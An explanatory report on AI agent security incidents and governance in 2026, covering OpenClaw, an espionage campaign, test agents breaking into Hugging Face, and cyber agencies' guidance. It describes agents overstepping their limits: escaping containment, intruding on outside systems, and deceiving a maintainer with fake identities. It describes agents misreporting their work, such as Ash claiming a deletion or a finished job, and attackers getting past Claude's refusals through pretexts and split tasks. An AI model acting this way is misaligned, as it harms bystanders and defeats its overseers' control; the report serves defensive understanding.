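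The agents did most of what these outsiders asked. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail setup and reported success. Its owner lost the use of the account but could still see the email on the provider's website.

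The agents also refused a lot. What they refused often depended on how or where somebody asked.

| An agent refused to | But an agent did |
|---|---|
| Give an outsider the Social Security number in an email | Send the same outsider the whole email, including the number |
| Obey an outsider who had taken the owner's display name in a shared channel | Obey the same outsider in a new private channel, and delete its own memory files |
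| Follow commands hidden in an image or dressed up as system messages | Follow rules that an outsider had added to a shared document |
| Move a file for a researcher | Move it for the same researcher, when she asked a different agent |

An access rule barring outsiders from reading the owner's mail would have treated the requests in both columns alike, whether the outsider asked for one number or the whole message. Missing access control was also the most common fault in the agents that NVIDIA's Red Team could exploit.

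Two agents that a researcher told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. More worryingly, when Ash was asked to monitor a file in the same experiments, it started two background programs that would never stop and said the job was done.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to measure how often. They did not record every failed attack, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the paper. Ash, an agent that ran on Kimi, was involved in most of the worst cases. The model may be the reason, or researchers may just have given Ash more attention.

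The heartbeats and scheduled jobs also often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. The results are therefore better evidence about an agent that many people can talk to than about one left alone for weeks.

Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, switched off the safeguards, used no sandbox, and presented the results as what ordinary users get. He also says that, by design, sharing an agent with people one does not trust gives them its access. The first objection weakens the cases involving destructive commands but has little bearing on the leaked emails, because an agent that manages a mailbox must be able to read and send mail whatever other rights it has.

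The second objection is consistent with the documentation but hard to act on in practice. Anyone can email an agent that reads email. In August 2026, OpenClaw released version 2.0 with shared sessions, which it promoted as a way to go "multiplayer with your family or team". Team members may trust one another with a shopping list but not with everyone's messages. According to The Register, the shared sessions had no file-level or network-level boundaries.

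### Memory as a risk

The shared document in the table best shows what persistent memory adds. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" when agents should behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash of the date, it read the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. After he added a list of banned members, it removed people from the server. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

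An attack like EchoLeak ended with Copilot's answer. The constitution let its author keep instructing Ash and change the instructions whenever he liked. An owner who inspected the memory file between changes would have found an ordinary link to a document that the agent had helped to write.

Memory also makes cleaning up harder. When a researcher demanded that Ash forget her, it deleted her name from its files and said the record was gone, but the name was still in its current conversation. A company that finds a client's data in an employee's agent has the same problem on a larger scale, because it would need to clear the long-term memory, the daily logs, any open session and whatever the agent has already sent to others.

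### How the project changed

By the autumn OpenClaw was better run. Steinberger used to make the releases alone, but a second employee of the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit set up after he joined OpenAI in February, now shares that work. Each release goes through scripted checks and sign-off. The project moved many functions out of the core program into plugins, so that a tampered component has fewer ways to reach users. It is also replacing stored keys with references, to keep credentials out of prompts and logs. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* describes the threats to the agent and to ClawHub.

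In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarised a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The review confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high in severity and none critical, and the project fixed all those that needed action. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the OpenAI-backed programme that included the review. OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, so the sponsor was not independent of the project, but the published list of 24 flaws is evidence that the reviewers did not ignore problems.

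The audit found that OpenClaw sometimes checked a permission only when a task began. If an employer withdraws access to a folder on Tuesday, a task started on Monday might keep reading it. This matters little in a coding session that ends after an hour, but an always-on agent can have tasks open for days.

The defaults have changed less. The Register pointed out in August that version 2.0 made installation much easier but still left the sandbox switched off. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's October test of a later version on a Mac mini, in which the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace. OpenClaw's built-in audit had warned that the sandbox was off. This was one person's test with a small model, but it is consistent with The Register's report. People who choose OpenClaw because it is now easy to install are probably the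 least likely to run an audit or understand the warning.

### Whether to ban it

Governments reacted early. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about the flaws that Techzine described. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, while local governments in several Chinese technology hubs announced support for businesses built on it.

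Companies have moved towards versions of OpenClaw they can control. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was internally testing a desktop product based on it. NVIDIA packaged OpenClaw with OpenShell. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs agents in containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. ai.com advertised an easy and secure OpenClaw during the Super Bowl, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name and thought it looked like vaporware.

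The main argument for banning OpenClaw is that a company's security team could not review the software as fast as it changed. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, and version 2.0 combined more than 16,000 sets of changes. One of OpenClaw's maintainers also warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who does not understand a command line, which includes most employees.

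However, people who find OpenClaw useful may keep using it secretly despite a ban. An employee can run it at home, where the company can't monitor it, and forward work email to it. Someone who has broken a rule is also less likely to report that the agent has leaked a key, and replacing a key helps most in the first hours after a leak. The surveys suggest that many companies already have agents they do not know about. How many people ignore a ban is unknown, so this argument relies more on experience with other unapproved software than on evidence about OpenClaw.

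The argument is strongest against a ban that the employer announces but does not enforce. An employer can also require an administrator's approval before any outside program connects to a work account, which Vercel's settings apparently did not. It can also search its computers for OpenClaw with tools such as CrowdStrike's. These measures protect the company's accounts even from employees who disagree with the rule, but they don't stop forwarded email unless the company also blocks automatic forwarding.

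For a bank or a hospital, that is probably the right course, at least while the sandbox is off by default. A software company with curious engineers may do better to offer an approved installation on a separate machine, with the sandbox on, a short list of reviewed skills and accounts of its own. Shapira and colleagues mention read-only calendar access as one such limit. But many people wanted OpenClaw because it could read everything and act on it, and some of them will not find the restricted version interesting enough to use.

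## The 2025 espionage campaign and Hugging Face: attacks by other people's agents

An employer that keeps OpenClaw off its computers, or uses no agents at all, can still be attacked by agents that other people run. In 2025 spies used a coding agent against about 30 organisations. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told the agents to attack it. The targets had not deployed these agents, so they could not narrow the agents' permissions, require approvals or switch them off.

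### Spies with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic believes with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

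Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The group got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing a client's defences. It also split the attack into small jobs that each looked like routine technical work. A safeguard that judges one request at a time can miss an attack like this, because the harm comes from combining the jobs. The activity went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities.

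Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at "a handful" of roughly 30 targets. If that means five, the group succeeded about one time in six. Even this low rate may be good for espionage, since access to a single government agency may be worth many failures, and Anthropic says the group got into government agencies and major technology companies.

The group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers already use and used almost no malware of its own, so defenders faced familiar techniques. The agent added the ability to work on many targets at once with few people.

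### How much of the work the agent did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and people did the rest. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which reached thousands at the peak, with several operations a second. No person could work that fast, so this is good evidence that software was carrying out the steps. It is weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation or say what it counted as a unit of work.

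The human share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people supplied about 4 per cent of the time in the first example and 5 per cent in the second, well below Anthropic's own estimate of the human share.

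But people made a much larger share of the decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, approved the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That is a fair description of how the labour was done, but people were still in command.

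The operators had to stay involved to check everything Claude claimed, because it often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can verify very little of the account. The report names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own logs. Security researchers criticised these omissions when the report appeared. It also doesn't explain the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic could observe only what the group did with Claude, so if the operators also did a lot of work by hand, the agent's share of the whole campaign was smaller than estimated.

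Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues in the same report that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers make it crucial for defence. The central claim is still believable, because a company is unlikely to invent an admission that its own product helped to break into government agencies. The percentage and the claim that this was a first rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

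The targets were fortunate that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, because Anthropic could notice the misuse, close the accounts and warn people. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have no supplier watching it.

### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills, and they had escaped an environment it had built to keep them off the internet.

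Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), concludes that the agents had inferred the platform might store the solutions to the test and tried to steal them. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a target.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to the test. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five is easy to misread, because it counts only customer content and leaves out everything the agents reached inside the company.

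Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or apps, and confirmed that its published software was clean. This was probably the most important finding for other organisations, whose developers download models from the platform and build them into products. A tampered model could therefore have spread much as the unauthorised release of Cline did.

The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the whole campaign they carried out about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions failed. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's false claims had slowed the spies down because a person had to check them. At Hugging Face nobody was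 checking the agents' work, and they kept trying until something worked.

They were also fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This spared Hugging Face some damage but not much of the recovery work, because a company has to replace every credential an intruder may have read, regardless of the intruder's intent.

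The attack also involved bystanders other than Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its agents had broken into four accounts on public services. The agents had also used a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured, and made it their base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised, but leaving that program unsecured was enough to make its customer part of an attack on a third company.

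### How Hugging Face noticed, and how it responded

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. That system linked several weak signals and flagged the intrusion. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face says this was difficult because the route that worked was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands that did not. An analyst who looked at the alerts one by one might have dismissed each of them.

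Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious alerts did not always reach staff that quickly before.

The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

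Hugging Face first gave the records to commercial AI models to reconstruct what the agents had done, but the models refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

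Claude models turned away real defenders in 2026, although Claude had helped spies who said they were defenders in 2025. The models were different and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in between, but the difficulty in both cases is that a model usually cannot check who is asking. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards. It advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one.

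### A week to find the owner

Hugging Face knew by 13 July that it had an intruder, but it took another week to learn whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again, which told them it had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies then realised that they were investigating the same incident.

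OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a run of the same test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders took an internal system offline after discovering that agents had compromised it. Cyber tests nevertheless resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

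OpenAI's first public statements left out much of this. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted the company to share far more "so we can learn from it". OpenAI later published a detailed technical report and gave outside researchers access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the six days three of those researchers spent at the company.

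An ordinary victim could not count on the advantages Hugging Face had. The intruding agent belonged to a well-known company that wanted to help and had its own investigators. Even so, the two companies had to compare stolen credentials before either knew what had happened.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and to give up any profits it made from them.

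California's complaint accuses OpenAI of testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He could cite the 27 June alert as evidence, but a court would have to decide whether activity inside OpenAI's research systems should have led the company to expect an attack on another organisation's systems.

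OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. This may help OpenAI rebut the charge that it was unusually careless. It helps less on foreseeability, because it is hard to call a risk unforeseeable when the whole industry recognises it. However, the other laboratories disclosed their own incidents only after OpenAI's.

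Other states have taken an interest too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a group of 15 states and says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. This difference may turn out to be legally minor, but it matters for anyone writing rules, because a law that applied only when a model goes on sale would not have covered this break-in.

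Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an early program that spread across the internet after an experiment went wrong. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, agrees the act may be relevant, but says evidence of what an agent understood would not by itself settle the legal question of intent.

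### Other laboratories look back

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three break-ins by its models at other organisations, the earliest in April, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The models were doing hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration that left the test environment connected to the internet.

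Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports a similar case with the same testing company, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise. Meta then disclosed that a testing error had put one of its models online, where it exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

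The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's investigation found no evidence of harm outside the test.

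| Who ran the agents | How the agents got online | Who noticed first | How long it took | Who was on the receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got out of an isolated environment | Hugging Face | Days | Hugging Face and users of several other services |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | A setup error | Anthropic, in its later review | Months for the earliest case | Three organisations |
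| Meta | A testing error | Not reported | Not reported | One company |
| AISI | AISI allowed it | AISI's general security monitoring | Less than four days | Maintainers of an open-source project and other members of the public |

Ten of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, went beyond the limits, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and accounted for 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in their combined 44.

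These rates are not a reliable ranking. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and the runs were not independent, because agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Some of the prompts were also faulty and made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

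### Tests with the safeguards turned down

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected the laboratories had staged the incidents to show off their models. This is very hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the victim found the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI was sued over it.

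A better reason for caution is that all of these were tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had removed or reduced the safeguards customers normally get, to measure the most a model could do. Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the three cases, points out that none of them happened in an ordinary commercial deployment. OpenAI says the protections in its products would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a company's invoice-processing agent will break into its suppliers' systems.

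The caveat is less reassuring for potential victims. Hugging Face's systems were just as exposed whether or not the agents were part of a test. In the espionage campaign, the attackers used a commercial product with its safeguards in place and got past them with their prompts.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to calling these agents "rogue" because the word can hide the human decisions behind each incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm, as GTG-1002 did. Her description fits the cases in which an agent mistook a real website for part of an exercise, but less so AISI's worst case, because nobody had asked that agent to deceive a volunteer.

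Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more troubled by the agents themselves. Agents from several developers have taken unauthorised actions when those looked useful. He thinks this may be hard to train out, because it still happens even though the laboratories stand to lose a lot of money from it.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the incidents as one kind of accident. OpenAI's agents got out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's had internet access by mistake, and AISI's were given it deliberately. In his view, "The common failure was that they weren’t being monitored."

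This is slightly overstated. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI in June, but OpenAI's staff let the run continue. AISI's staff shut down every run within an hour of being alerted by its general monitoring, but AISI had no system that watched the agents during the test and could have blocked them immediately. It is now building one and will require its testers to justify internet access each time. NVIDIA's safety platform, launched in September, addresses the same gap with a monitor on separate hardware.

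Laboratories that monitor their own agents protect outsiders only from those agents. Spies who run their own agents will not shut them down when an alert goes off, so a possible target also needs to detect intruders itself. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. According to Lowenstein Sandler, none of the three organisations that Claude entered had noticed, and Claude had got in partly through weak passwords and credentials left on an exposed page. An organisation can fix both without knowing anything about agents, and AISI's advice to businesses also starts with the security basics.

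## The guidance of six cyber agencies, and who is responsible for an agent

Governments were recommending ordinary security measures for agents before the break-ins of summer 2026. On 1 May six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, wrote in its announcement that agents were increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

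The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Some chapters are mainly for the developers and vendors of agents, and others are mainly for the organisations that operate them. A company that buys an agent is in the second group, but the agencies suggest that it also read the developers' chapters when choosing a product.

The guidance is a set of recommendations with no legal force. In their disclaimer, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the material as general and not legal advice, and they accept no liability for it. The guidance could still matter after an incident, when a customer or regulator might ask why a company gave an agent access that six agencies had advised against.

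### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate them with invented scenarios.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has access it does not need, or when someone else uses the agent's access. In the agencies' scenario, a company has an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

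Design and configuration risks exist before the agent has done anything. For example, a company connects an outside scheduling tool to an agent that handles support tickets, and grants the tool broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the tool, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. Because the company has not properly separated its agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Auditors later found a similar fault in OpenClaw.

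Behavioural risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. The agencies also include prompt injection in this category. Another risk they include is the possibility that an agent behaves differently when it appears to be under test, which makes a good test result less reassuring to a buyer.

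Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. In the agencies' example, a small flaw in the coordinating software makes several agents replan repeatedly and pass vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which plants instructions and reaches sensitive data. The example involves so many failures that its likelihood is hard to judge, and the agencies cite no real case.

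Accountability risks arise when something goes wrong and nobody can work out why. For example, several agents might together approve a payment that should not have gone out. If each handled only part of the job and the logs are scattered, the company cannot tell which agent or design decision caused the error. More logging helps only up to a point, because agents' logs are often long, repetitive and hard to search.

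These categories overlap. The agencies list the agent that deleted firewall logs under behavioural risks, although it could delete them only because it had too much access. The PocketOS deletion involved a token with too many permissions, backups stored with the original data and a bad guess by the agent, so it fits three categories. A company should therefore check each of its agents against all five categories.

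### Low-risk tasks and reversible actions

The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". For repetitive work, they suggest considering alternatives first, including dropping a process that has little value. They advise organisations that do deploy an agent to give it limited access at first and extend that access in stages.

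Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies also want organisations to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency. Resilience means that a failure stays small and the rest of the system keeps working. Reversibility means that people can undo what the agent did. For example, an agent that pays invoices could send each payment at once or hold it in a queue until the next morning. The queue delays payments by up to a day, but it gives a clerk time to cancel a payment to a fraudster, which the company might never recover once it is sent.

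The agencies advise caution because current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If nobody can show that an agent is safe, it makes sense to limit what it can damage.

Many organisations already use agents well outside these limits. Office assistants read confidential email, and coding agents often run with a developer's own credentials. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

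The agencies' advice is also slightly inconsistent. The introduction says to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but the conclusion says to start with those tasks. The chapters in between recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. The agencies seem to mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and add stronger controls before going further.

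### Whether the advice is too cautious

Agents are often most useful for the work that the low-risk rule excludes. For example, an assistant that cannot read confidential email is of limited help to a manager. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. Some employees installed OpenClaw without asking, which shows how easily this can happen.

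The rule could also weaken security. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) points out that agents already search for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Hugging Face used a model to analyse records full of stolen credentials. An organisation that kept AI away from everything sensitive would lose such help, but its attackers would still have it.

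OpenAI sells agents, and the Forum represents AI developers, so both benefit from wider use of agents. The Forum also wrote in March, before the guidance appeared, and asked for clear security guidance rather than objecting to it.

Much of the disagreement depends on how to measure risk. OpenAI's guide measures it by the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can cause before another person or system has to make an independent decision. By this measure, an agent that prepares large refunds for a clerk to approve can be safer than a meeting scheduler with an administrator's token. A company could therefore reasonably let an agent do important work within firm limits.

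The agencies' caution about sensitive data is easier to defend than their caution about important tasks. An agent that reads a confidential file may leak it, and nobody can reliably take back a leaked file. OpenAI makes the same point about disclosure.

### Who is responsible for what

OpenAI's August 2026 guide divides responsibility between the company that deploys an agent and the supplier of the model or platform, according to who operates each part.

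| | The company runs the agent | The supplier runs the agent | Each runs part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | The company; the supplier runs only the model | The supplier | Either one; connections inside the company's systems remain the company's job |
| Who holds the credentials | The company | The supplier must protect any that it stores | The supplier for those it stores, the company for the rest |
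| Who sets the permissions | The company | The company decides who may use the agent, what it may reach and when a person must approve | The company, for the access it grants |
| Who answers for the result | The company | The company | The company |

This division works fairly well for Drift. Salesloft stored the tokens, so it was responsible for protecting them, while each customer was responsible for how much access its token gave.

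The last row is harder to accept. When Microsoft 365 Copilot had the EchoLeak flaw, customers apparently had no setting that could have prevented a leak. A law firm whose contract leaked would still have had to explain the leak to its client, and in that sense would have answered for the result. But whether the firm could recover its losses from Microsoft would depend on the law and its agreement with Microsoft, not on the guide.

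OpenAI supplies models, so it benefits from a rule that holds the deployer responsible for the outcome. The guide makes the supplier responsible for running the model and processing the data it receives, but doesn't explicitly assign it any responsibility for the model's mistakes. The guide also includes little about the other companies involved. At PocketOS, three suppliers each provided part of the system, and the design of the storage service contributed to the damage.

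The same rule applies to OpenAI. It deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so under its own guide it is responsible for the outcome, whatever a court decides in California's suit.

The six agencies tell organisations to assign legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies, but they do not divide responsibility between supplier and customer. They also ask vendors to make safe settings the default, which gives suppliers a larger role than the last row of OpenAI's division suggests.

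### NIST's unfinished controls and OWASP's list

The agencies are cautious because standards are immature, so it matters how quickly those standards develop. NIST asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

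The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests, including a version of NIST's controls for agents, enforcement by fixed rules, narrow credentials, and human oversight that increases with risk. Such oversight would be more flexible than confining agents to low-risk work.

NIST has not yet provided the agent controls. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI through "overlays". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as "proposed use cases". It includes an outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The October update announced a new name for the project, under the executive order that also put "Super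 Intelligence" into the Census Bureau's survey.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a broader programme that began in February. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents prove their identity. Any guidelines it produces will be voluntary.

OWASP has already published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which is also voluntary. The six agencies and OpenAI refer readers to it, and organisations cited it in their filings to NIST. The agencies warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks on agents, but the OWASP document they name in that warning is the older list for language models. A company can use the newer list to question a supplier, although the list cannot show whether a particular product avoids the risks.

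### SAFE: a proposal for sharing incidents

Better standards depend on knowing how agents fail, but companies often keep that knowledge to themselves. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend controls. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped draft the proposal as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July.

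Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the duties in the draft. Members would report cases where an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it should not. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

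Under the draft, members would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The draft would therefore cover break-ins like those by Anthropic's models, although reporting deadlines do not help until someone discovers the incident.

The deadline for the first report would have made little difference at Hugging Face, which told the public three days after it cut off the intruding agents. A report from OpenAI about its earlier warnings could have been more useful if SAFE had counted them as near misses.

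But SAFE would bind only its members, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of the alliance at its launch (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

The draft also gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose, so their lawyers may hesitate to send an outside body a detailed record of a failure that could lead to a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that agree with the proposal may still be reluctant to report an embarrassing incident.

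NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. But NVIDIA itself advises against trusting the harness to enforce firm limits, which weakens the comparison, because an agent that could alter its harness might also alter the record. The six agencies recommend isolating agents to prevent them from writing to the logs.

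The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expects the move to ease worries about NVIDIA's control. That September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it is unclear how much support the guidelines will attract.

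### What a small organisation can do

The six agencies recommend more than 100 practices, including cryptographic checks that an agent is running unmodified code. A company with 12 employees and no security team cannot carry out most of them. It can ask its supplier about the technical ones and concentrate on the decisions only it can make.

Letting a supplier run the agent usually makes sense for such a company, because the supplier maintains the harness and fixes its flaws. The company still has to decide what the agent may read and do. OpenAI's checklist begins with an inventory of every agent, its owner, its purpose and its access. In a small company this inventory can fit on one page, but it should include the tools that employees have connected to their work accounts themselves.

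A lettings agency that wants an agent to answer enquiries about flats can give the agent its own login, with access to the public listings and a separate enquiries mailbox but not to tenants' bank details. The agent drafts replies, and an employee approves and sends them. If a malicious email hijacks the agent, the agent might write a foolish draft or expose other people's enquiries, but it cannot reach the bank details. With 200 enquiries a day, employees will probably start sending drafts without reading them, so the limits on the agent's access matter more than the employees' approval.

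The agency should either block the agent from making payments and deletions or require a person to approve each one. It also needs a backup that the agent's login cannot delete, and should test restoring from it at least once. Someone should check the permissions again when the supplier adds a feature, because OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connection to make changes.

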